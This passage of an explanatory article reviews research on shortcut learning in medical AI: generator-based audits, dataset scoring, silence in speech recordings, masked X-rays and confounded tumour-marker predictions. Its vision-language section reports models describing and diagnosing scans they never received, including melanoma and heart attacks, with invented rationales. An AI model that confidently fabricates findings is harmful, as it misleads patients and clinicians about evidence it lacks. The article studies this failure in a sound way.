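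The evidence for the other cues in the dermatology audit depends on the generators changing only attributes that affect the classifier's output. The new discriminator removes one reason for them to add irrelevant changes, but the penalties still allow such changes, so DeGrave and colleagues go too far in arguing that every attribute that differs within a pair must matter to the classifier. The round-trip penalty requires only that the generator can undo a change. If a generator made skin pinker whenever it darkened a lesion, and could reverse both changes, the dermatologists would list both even if only the darkening affected the output. Retraining the generators produced the same differences, which makes accidents of training a less likely explanation but would not rule out an irrelevant change that every generator of this design learns to make.

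Realistic images don't solve this problem either. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, reports that eye specialists could hardly tell them from real ones. Realism helps because obvious flaws would distract an expert, but a perfectly realistic hair can still have no effect on the classifier's output. The best check is to change the suspected attribute on its own, which the researchers achieved only for tint in the audit.

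Even with these gaps, the method produces results that experts can discuss in medical terms. Other groups have developed similar methods. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a procedure at Google that also combines generated images with review by experts from several fields. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies the idea to tissue slides, where heat maps have the same limitation as they do for skin images.

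### Auditing the data before there is a model

The dermatology audit needed a finished classifier, generators that each took a week to a month to train, and many hours of expert time. Another approach is to examine the data for shortcuts that any model could learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023) proposed a method for doing this with medical images and tested it with artificial cues, some nearly imperceptible, and hundreds of trained models. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the approach to text and patient records under the name G-AUDIT. They work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

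G-AUDIT gives two scores to every recorded attribute $A$, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain one is about it, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. The difference is called mutual information. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a text marker is on 90 percent of the positive films and 10 percent of the negative ones, as in the example at the start, learning whether a film has the marker reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the utility is 0.53. If the marker is on half of each group, the utility is zero. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for chance and for the number of categories.)

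A useful attribute is dangerous only if a model can recognise it in the input. To measure *detectability*, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the input $X$. They collect its predictions $\hat{A}$ by cross-validation and calculate

$$\text{MI}(A;\hat{A})$$

This calculation can overstate how detectable an attribute is. If most older patients in a dataset have cancer, for example, a network could guess a patient's age by recognising the cancer, even if nothing else in the image revealed it. When the disease causes the visible signs in the images, G-AUDIT therefore trains one network on the positive cases and another on the negative ones. It does not separate patients by outcome when the inputs cause the outcome, as when an illness leads to death, because doing so would create false associations. Among patients who died, for example, those without injuries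 are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injuries and disease are unrelated in the population.

### Cameras, clinics and missing rulers

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 dermoscopic images, with labels for malignant and benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
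| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image size have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could recognise the year and original size even though the researchers had first reduced all images to the same size. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest scores.

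Ignoring the adjustments, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to a marker on about 63 percent of the positive images and 37 percent of the negative ones. To estimate how much such a correlation could harm a model, the researchers inserted an artificial marker into the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and trained a model at each level. They then tested the models on images where the marker always indicated the wrong answer. When the artificial marker had the same utility as the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the correlation would seldom reverse completely at a new hospital, and a model may not recognise a real camera as easily as an artificial marker.

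Rulers are a well-known artefact of dermoscopic images, but they don't appear in the table because the dataset doesn't record which images contain one. G-AUDIT can only score recorded attributes. The free-text descriptions in the dermatology audit aren't limited to recorded attributes, but they omit whatever experts can't see or put into words.

The scores also describe what a model could exploit, which may differ from what a trained model uses. Skin colour had no utility in ISIC 2019, yet the dermatology audit found that darker surrounding skin made classifiers more likely to predict cancer, especially one trained on ISIC images. If that classifier was responding to skin tone, it might have learned from lesions that dark pigment is a bad sign and then applied this to dark skin, which its training images did not include. Conversely, a model might ignore the camera despite its high score,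 or an attribute with two high scores might be a real sign of the disease. Drenkow and colleagues therefore treat the scores as hypotheses and leave it to medical experts to decide which attributes are legitimate.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the model

Between the data and the output lies the embedding, the list of numbers into which a network condenses an image before making its prediction. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, offer software with more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts there. They look for information about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, that remains in the embedding $E$ among patients with the same label:

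$$I(E; A \mid Y) > 0$$

The software counts how many methods flag a shortcut, because single methods can be badly wrong. Three of the methods flagged one every time on artificial embeddings that contained none. The researchers tested the software on chest X-rays rather than skin images. Of the other ten methods, three to five detected the patient's sex in embeddings from one dataset, and two or three did in another. A chest X-ray shows the patient's sex, so detecting sex in the embedding is weak evidence that it affects the diagnosis.

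To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers can vary its correlation with the disease. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, which studies a technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Even after they corrected the visible artefacts, networks could distinguish two devices of the same make and model with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 when given only 3 by 3 millimetre patches. They then trained models to detect narrowed arteries. When more of the sick patients in the training data had been scanned on one device, the AUC fell steadily as this correlation weakened or reversed in the test data. Models trained without the correlation had a stable AUC across the test sets.

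## Tests that remove the evidence: silent recordings, masked images and absent scans

Bender and colleagues could vary the correlation between device and disease because they knew which device had produced each scan. Developers who don't suspect a particular shortcut can still test for shortcuts if they know where the real evidence is. They remove that evidence and measure how well the model performs on what is left. If the marker-only pneumonia model still scores 90 percent after developers black out the lungs, its original score of 90 percent was not evidence that it used the lungs.

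Developers can do this in two ways. They can train a new model on inputs without the evidence, as Ong Ly and colleagues did by shuffling pixels, to see whether the data contain a shortcut. Or they can test a trained model on the altered inputs. If it succeeds, it can use a shortcut, but it may still use the right feature when that feature is present. Suppose a model outputs "pneumonia" if it detects either the marker or a cloudy patch in the lungs, and the patch appears on all positive films and no others. Its accuracy is 95 percent on whole films and 90 percent without the lungs. The small drop makes the lungs look unimportant, although the model responds to every cloudy patch.

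Removal can also be incomplete or add new information. If software cuts out the lungs along their edges, the outline of the hole still shows the size of the heart between them. A low score can mislead too, because the model may fail only because none of its training images had holes in them.

### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

Alzheimer's disease affects language, so researchers have trained models to detect it from recorded speech. Many have used the Pitt corpus, a public collection of recordings in which older people describe a drawing to an interviewer. Liu, Feng and colleagues became suspicious when their model reached 97.2 percent accuracy on this corpus, since similar models usually reach about 80 percent on other datasets (*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, 2024).

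They used the transcripts' timestamps to split each recording into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. They joined the silent segments into one piece, which discarded the length of the pauses, and trained new models on the first 35 seconds. For comparison, they did the same with recordings in Mandarin and with ADReSS and ADReSSo, two subsets of the Pitt corpus whose organisers had reduced the noise and evened out the volume.

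| Dataset | Accuracy, whole recordings | Accuracy, silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt corpus, after noise reduction and volume adjustment | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |
| Mandarin recordings | 81.0% | 57.3% |

A program could classify the original recordings almost perfectly from silence alone. After Liu and colleagues reduced the noise and adjusted the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63.1 percent, about what a program would score by always answering "Alzheimer's disease", since 168 of the 267 participants had the diagnosis. The same processing barely changed the results for whole Mandarin recordings (81.0 to 80.7 percent), so it probably removed background noise rather than signs of the disease. The researchers did not establish why the background differed between patients and healthy people.

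Liu and colleagues tested what a speech model relies on by training it only on participants' speech and then testing it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis with 83.1 percent accuracy, compared with 64.1 percent in the Mandarin dataset. The model had therefore learned something besides how patients talk. But Liu and colleagues don't report whether the interviewers' speech came from sessions held out of training. If those sessions were also used in training, the model may have recognised the background of individual sessions.

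### Five more speech datasets

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used a speech detector to separate speech from silence, and trained classifiers on whole recordings, on silence, and on the first second of each recording, which often contains no speech from the participant. The table gives their results with features from wav2vec 2.0, the speech network that Liu and colleagues also used. The F1 scores are averages over the classes, weighted by class size.

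| Dataset and task | Whole recording | Silence | First second | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech (dysarthria) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

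Jouaiti and Ma's conclusion that silence frequently matched or exceeded whole recordings "across all datasets" is too broad. In the MDVR-KCL dataset, without noise reduction, silence was much less useful than the whole recording with all three sets of features they tried. Reducing the noise first raised the score for silence to 0.87 with one set. Such large changes may be due to chance, because the dataset has 37 speakers and only about a fifth of them were in the test set. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so its test set contained about three.

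The depression result is also less alarming than it looks. The classifier had a weighted F1 score of 0.74 on both silence and whole recordings, which mainly shows that it detected depression poorly from either. About 76 percent of the DAIC-WOZ participants were not depressed, so labelling everyone as not depressed would give a score of about 0.66.

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the researchers predicted each recording's site instead of a diagnosis. Silence was enough to identify the site, so it would be a shortcut in any dataset where patients and healthy people were recorded at different sites.

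For TORGO, the researchers also calculated Shapley values, and the most important features were measures of loudness. Loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings, but dysarthria also changes it, so we can't tell from the Shapley values whether the classifier used a shortcut. After the researchers equalised the volume, the F1 score with the same features was 0.83, and measures of the voice's resonance became the most important. Equalising the volume removes the suspected shortcut, but also any real evidence of dysarthria in the loudness.

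### X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied both versions of the test to images. They took 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained DenseNet-121 networks to recognise five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, pneumothorax and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained networks on each of five versions of the images:

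- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They then tested every network on every version. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs and covers the heart, which the precise outline leaves visible.

When the training and test images were masked in the same way, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even with the whole rectangle missing. For pneumonia, networks trained and tested without the rectangle still reached 0.74. Simple models that used only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. The borders of the films must therefore have contained more information than these three facts.

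Networks trained on full images did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs. With only the lungs, their AUC was close to or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and collapsed tissue. This suggests that they relied on the surroundings, but some of the drop in AUC probably came from the masking itself, because a film without lungs looks more like a full film than lungs on a black background do. The networks' internal representations fit this explanation. Their average similarity to the representations of the full film was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs, where 1 means identical.

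A tight mask can also remove real evidence. Effusion, for example, collects at the edge of the lungs, and the networks came close to their scores on full images only when the researchers enlarged the visible area well beyond the lungs. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) similarly reports that tight masks lowered the performance of networks trained on masked films and looser masks partly restored it.

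To check whether films with the lungs masked out still showed the conditions, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 films with various masks. The films without visible lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and he found two, both on films where the mask followed the lungs' outline. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This supports the suspicion that the networks used cues that doctors do not, although one reader who had no information about the patients is a weak standard.

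The researchers explained the network's answers with SHAP, which covers parts of an image and estimates Shapley values from the changes in output. On full films, SHAP showed a network using both the heart and a pacemaker to detect an enlarged heart. On films without lungs, it highlighted areas at the edge where the researchers could see no reason for the network's answer. The masking test had shown that usable information remained, but neither method could identify it.

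### Eye images and the size of the mask

The networks seemed to pass the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially from the size of the pale cup relative to the disc around it.

| Part of the image in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
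| Without the disc, precise outline | 0.58 |
| Without the disc, rectangle | 0.44 |
| Only the disc, precise outline | 0.78 |
| Only the disc, rectangle | 0.64 |

The networks did poorly without the disc and best when only the disc was visible. SHAP also highlighted the disc, so an expert checking the heat maps would have approved the networks. But a precise mask shows how large the disc is, and size alone does not indicate glaucoma. To test whether the networks used size, Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images and left the other images unchanged. The AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the size of the visible area, so some of the 0.78 may have come from the outline of the mask and not from the cup.

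The researchers also tested the networks on outside collections, where those trained without the lungs or disc usually scored close to chance. Their shortcuts may have been specific to the original data. But the scores could also have been low because the outside images were unmasked and these networks had been trained only on masked ones.

### Diagnoses of scans that nobody supplied

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. A tester can easily remove the evidence by asking about a scan without including it. In *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without any images. They call an answer a *mirage* if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt or pointing out that there is no image.

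According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, researchers tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60 percent of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time.

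In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe and diagnose a brain MRI, chest X-ray, heart recording, tissue slide or mole. They repeated each request 200 times. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases were more common in total. These included heart attacks and melanoma, which require urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis that wasn't based on any image. The models' chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than the programming interfaces used in the study, but not when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

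The exact rates are less certain than the effect, because GPT-5 judged the answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two other automated judges with human labels and found that both overestimated how often models produced mirages.

### Benchmark scores without images

A model that describes an image when none is provided may still use the images it does receive. Asadi and colleagues therefore also tested four models with and without the images on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way.

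These percentages need to be compared with guessing. The VQA-RAD benchmark questions used here are all yes-or-no, so a model that gets 80 percent right with the images would still get about 50 percent right by guessing without them, which is about 63 percent of its original score. The other two medical benchmarks have five options per question, so guessing gives about 20 percent. The table shows the results for three of the models. The accuracies without images are calculated from the numbers of correct answers in the preprint.

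| Model | MicroVQA, with images | MicroVQA, without | MedXpertQA-MM, with images | MedXpertQA-MM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 37.9% |

All three did far better than guessing, so the text of many questions must help to answer them. But the preprint also claims that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. The numbers for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this, since images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA-MM.

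The researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the large models and exceeded the average radiologist by more than 10 percent, although the radiologists had not studied 100,000 earlier questions. Like the silence experiment, this result shows that the dataset contains patterns a model can exploit without the evidence it is supposed to use. It does not show that the large models exploit the same patterns.

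Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without seeing the image. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. Because 15.4 percent is worse than guessing, it can't be a fair measure of how well the model uses images. The procedure keeps only questions that the model has already answered wrongly once without the image, and the model may repeat its mistake wherever the image doesn't help. The researchers recommend using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used for the cleaning.

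They also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Developers who use such an instruction to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some.

### Supplying the wrong scan

Removing an image can't show how much a model uses an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced each X-ray with another patient's instead of removing it. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. The correct answer for the replacement was either the same as for the original or the opposite. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

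| System | Accuracy on original films | Correct answers that changed, same-answer film | Correct answers that changed, opposite-answer film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, receives no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
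| RAD-DINO, receives only the image | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the correct answer had changed. The first three models did respond to the content of the film, but they kept about half of their correct answers when those answers had become wrong. Much of this failure must come from misreading the second film rather than ignoring it, because RAD-DINO, which uses only the image, also failed to change 40 percent of its answers.

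The swaps also show that removing the film can mislead if used alone. Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64 percent of its correct answers without a film, which suggests that it largely ignored the images, yet it changed its answers much more often when a swap changed the correct answer. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about a finding without a film, but it was still unreliable when it had one. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists were right 86 and 82 percent of the time, and the systems between 50 and 73 percent.

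Lotfinia and colleagues then blacked out only the area where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 29.8 percent of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, compared with 3.0 percent when a patch of the same size covered a far corner and 9.6 percent when it covered a comparable part of the chest. Covering the marked area changed only 6.3 percent of RAD-DINO's correct answers. A model that depends entirely on the image can therefore seem not to need the marked area, perhaps because it uses evidence of the same disease elsewhere in the film.

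Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gradually degraded images with blur or noise and let the models answer "I don't know". They started with images that a model had identified correctly and confidently, so later failures could not be due to a disease the model had never recognised. Of three models, only MedGemma had enough such images for the full analysis. When its share of confident, correct answers had fallen to a level no better than giving the same answer every time, it still gave a diagnosis for 16 to 100 percent of the images, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. Hao and Floresca caution that the model may still have used what remained of the image for some of these diagnoses.

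Medical models often receive a written report along with the scan, and the report may contain the answer. *ModaLens* (2026) therefore keeps the report fixed, varies the image and measures how much the model's answers change. These later audits mostly cover models whose weights are public, so they can't show whether newer commercial models still produce mirages as often as the models in the Stanford study did.

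### Written reasons as explanations

A vision-language model can also produce a written rationale that, unlike a heat map, names a cloudy patch and gives a reason it suggests pneumonia. The model produces this rationale the same way it produces the answer, by generating likely text, so the rationale may not describe what determined the answer.

A model can produce a plausible rationale for an image it never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked which tissue a slide showed, without supplying a slide, GPT-5 output "kidney" with a rationale describing the kidney's filtering units. Claude Sonnet 4.5 output "heart muscle" with a rationale describing its branching fibres. A pathologist would accept the features in both, but neither rationale could have come from an image. The small model trained without images also generated rationales that the researchers sometimes couldn't distinguish from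 the reference explanations. An expert who compared these rationales with a list of intended features would approve them.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the rationale is sound either. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, in which more than a third of the correct answers to clinical image questions had a flawed rationale. The flaw was most often in the description of the image.

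A model's written rationale could count as evidence of the features it used if the rationale depended on the image and the answer depended on the rationale. Researchers have begun to test both links. *S-Chain* (2025) examines whether a medical model's written reasoning reflects the image regions it is supposed to describe, and proposes a training method that ties the text more closely to those regions. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. A change does not prove that the model normally reasons this way, because it might follow any text it is given, so the study controls for that possibility. Even if the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning may describe a scan that the model never received.

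## Tumour markers predicted from tissue slides: testing within subgroups

After a surgeon removes a tumour, a pathologist examines thin, dyed slices of it under a microscope. But the choice of treatment often depends on properties the dyes don't show directly, such as a gene mutation or whether the cells have oestrogen receptors. Doctors call these properties biomarkers, or markers, and normally need a separate laboratory test for each. Genetic tests are expensive and many patients can't get them, so researchers have trained models to predict markers from scans of the dyed slides that hospitals already make.

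The most successful example is microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA in tumours that can't repair copying mistakes. The review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which models detected 90 percent of tumours with MSI and correctly ruled it out in 86 percent of the others. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (Niehues, Quirke and colleagues, 2023) reports that one program for colorectal cancer received European approval in 2022.

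On a tissue slide, the misleading cue can be another real property of the tumour, whereas in most of the earlier cases it came from outside the disease, such as from a text marker or a scanner. Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur in colorectal tumours that also have MSI. Tumours with MSI tend to look distinctive, with solid sheets of cells, pools of mucus and many immune cells. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can score well by recognising this appearance, even if it detects nothing specific to BRAF.

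### Heat maps that highlight the tumour either way

Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained a model to predict many genetic alterations at once and tested it on 645 patients from other studies. Its heat maps for different markers highlighted similar areas. One tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation scored high for both, and both maps highlighted much the same tumour tissue. The maps rarely highlighted the pen marks that pathologists had left on most slides. An expert checking the maps would have concluded that the model relied on tumour tissue, and would have had no reason to suspect that its BRAF scores largely followed MSI.

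Naming the visible feature doesn't show which marker a model has detected either. Niehues and colleagues found that mucus was prominent in the patches of tissue with the highest BRAF scores, and concluded that their BRAF and MSI models detected distinct features. But mucus is also typical of tumours with MSI, as Gustav and colleagues point out.

When Gustav and colleagues retrained their model without MSI as one of its targets, the AUC for BRAF changed little, from 0.83 to 0.82 in one group of patients and from 0.77 to 0.76 in another. The appearance associated with MSI is still visible on the slides when the labels are withheld.

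### A good overall score with no skill in any subgroup

An invented example shows how to detect such a cue. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have a BRAF mutation. Of these 100, 80 have MSI, as do 90 of the other 900. One model detects only MSI, without error, and reports "BRAF mutation" whenever it finds MSI. A second model detects the BRAF mutation itself. It correctly classifies 80 percent of mutated tumours and 90 percent of unmutated ones, whether or not they have MSI.

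| Tumours | With BRAF mutation | Without BRAF mutation | AUC, model that detects only MSI | AUC, model that detects BRAF itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| With MSI | 80 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Without MSI | 20 | 810 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The first model gets most of its overall AUC from the 72 percent of pairs in which only the mutated tumour has MSI. In 2 percent, only the unmutated tumour has it. The remaining 26 percent are ties, in which both tumours have the same MSI status, and these are the only pairs within the subgroups. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

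Accuracy would be a poor measure here. Among tumours without MSI, the first model always predicts "no mutation" and is right 98 percent of the time, although it misses every mutation.

### Measuring the dependence between markers

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, applied this kind of test to 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first looked for markers that occur together, or avoid each other, more often than chance would predict. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' objections and the researchers' replies, describes the method. For each pair of markers, they calculated an odds ratio:

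$$OR = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of tumours with both markers, $n_{00}$ is the number with neither, and the other two are the numbers with only one. An odds ratio of 1 means the markers are independent. In the invented example, the odds ratio is $(80 \times 810)/(90 \times 20) = 36$, so the odds of a BRAF mutation are 36 times as high in tumours with MSI. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the markers were independent. Testing many pairs produces false alarms, so the researchers also limited their expected share among the reported associations.

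They then recalculated each model's AUC within subgroups defined by the markers and clinical features associated with its target, such as BRAF. They also used permutation tests to check for confounding. In the invented example, one could shuffle the MSI labels among tumours with the same BRAF status and recalculate the subgroup AUCs many times. The shuffled subgroups would have AUCs near 0.85, so the real value of 0.50 would stand out.

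### BRAF, MSI and tumour grade

Dawood and colleagues report that BRAF models performed substantially worse when tested within groups with the same MSI status, as did MSI models tested within groups with the same BRAF status. Niehues and colleagues had already published a similar comparison in a British trial. They trained new models within each subgroup, and also trained a simple model on only the patient's age, sex and tumour location.

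| Marker to predict | AUC, age, sex and location only | AUC, slides of all tumours | AUC, only tumours with the other marker | AUC, only tumours without the other marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| MSI | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The BRAF models did much worse when they could not rely on MSI, though still better than the invented model. The slides probably contain some information about BRAF even in tumours without MSI, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the AUC in that group runs from 0.56 to 0.76, although Niehues and colleagues call BRAF unpredictable there. MSI is easier to predict independently of BRAF, at least among the large majority of patients without a BRAF mutation.

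Compared with the simple model, slides improved the prediction of MSI from 0.80 to 0.94, but the prediction of BRAF only from 0.77 to 0.82. For another gene, PIK3CA, the slides reached 0.57 and the simple model 0.59.

Dawood and colleagues used tumour grade as their simple baseline. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks, and it is usually available before anyone runs a model. According to the University of Warwick's press release, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80 percent on some tasks and grade alone scored about 75 percent. These figures are labelled "accuracy scores" in the release but may be AUCs, the study's main measure. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, one of the researchers, says in the release that a model has merely "automated a shortcut" if it adds no information to the grade.

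However, a similar score doesn't prove that a model relies on grade, because two predictors can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. A better test is to combine them. When Niehues and colleagues tested their BRAF models on German patients, the AUC was 0.81 for slides, 0.78 for the simple clinical model and 0.85 for both together. The slides therefore added predictive information, even though they were hardly better than the clinical model by themselves.

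In breast cancer, the AUC for TP53 mutations also fell, from 0.84 for a model trained on all tumour grades to about 0.73 for models trained on single grades. To see whether such drops could persist in another hospital's data, Dawood and colleagues trained models on endometrial tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection, and tested them on tumours from another, CPTAC. The table shows the AUCs for TP53.

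| Model | TCGA, all grades | TCGA, high grade | CPTAC, all grades | CPTAC, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, predicts one marker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, predicts several markers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Another model's score fell from 0.70 on high-grade TCGA tumours to 0.36 on high-grade CPTAC tumours. The researchers attribute the decline to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less common in CPTAC. That could explain a drop across all grades, but it explains the drop among high-grade tumours less well, because a model that recognised only high grade would score about 0.5 among them in either collection. Either some other cue must have changed as well, or there were too few tumours for a reliable estimate.

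### Small subgroups and other objections

One reviewer in the Nature Biomedical Engineering file asked whether the models did badly because each subcategory contained too few training examples. Dawood and colleagues replied that more data alone would not solve the problem, since a dataset would need to cover nearly every combination of markers. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model trained only on grade 1 tumours can't use grade to predict a marker but also loses most of its training data, and either could lower its AUC. Training another model on equally few tumours of mixed grades could separate the two effects.

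Testing an existing model within subgroups avoids this problem, but small subgroups still make the result uncertain. With 20 mutated and 810 unmutated tumours, as in the invented example, a model that guesses at random would usually have an AUC between 0.37 and 0.63. Among tumours without MSI, Gustav and colleagues had 39 with a BRAF mutation and only three with a BMPR2 mutation. Holding several variables constant at once makes the subgroups smaller still, since five yes-or-no variables divide the patients into 32 groups. Like a dataset audit, subgroup testing covers only recorded variables.

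The same reviewer suspected that differences between populations, rather than between tumours, explained the results. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 White patients. The AUC for oestrogen receptors was 0.85 for all of them and 0.66 for those with grade 1 tumours. This makes ethnicity an unlikely cause of the drop, though it doesn't rule out the smaller training sets as a cause.

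Reviewers also asked whether better models would solve the problem. Most of the original results came from two kinds of model that combine information from many patches of a slide. For the revision, the researchers added the models shown in the endometrial table, which are based on TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. One of them learned to predict several markers together, which could have helped it tell them apart, but its AUC also fell within subgroups. The problem is therefore not limited to one type of model, although a method designed to separate the markers might still do better.

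### Whether a correlated marker is good enough

One reviewer raised a third objection, doubting that doctors would accept a prediction that is 90 percent accurate when a direct test for oestrogen receptors is readily available. Dawood and colleagues agree that the models cannot replace molecular tests. They suggest using the models to decide who gets the laboratory test, or for research on archived slides when no tissue is left to test.

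A model can be useful for triage without explaining why a tumour has a marker, as long as it misses few cases. Niehues and colleagues set the threshold of their MSI model to detect about 95 percent of cases. In the British trial, the model detected 236 of 245 tumours with MSI and correctly ruled out MSI in 890 of the other 1,529. A hospital could have skipped the laboratory test for about half of the patients, but it would have missed nine cases. With the same threshold, the model detected 90.5 percent of cases among the German patients, so it missed more than twice the share it had missed in the British trial.

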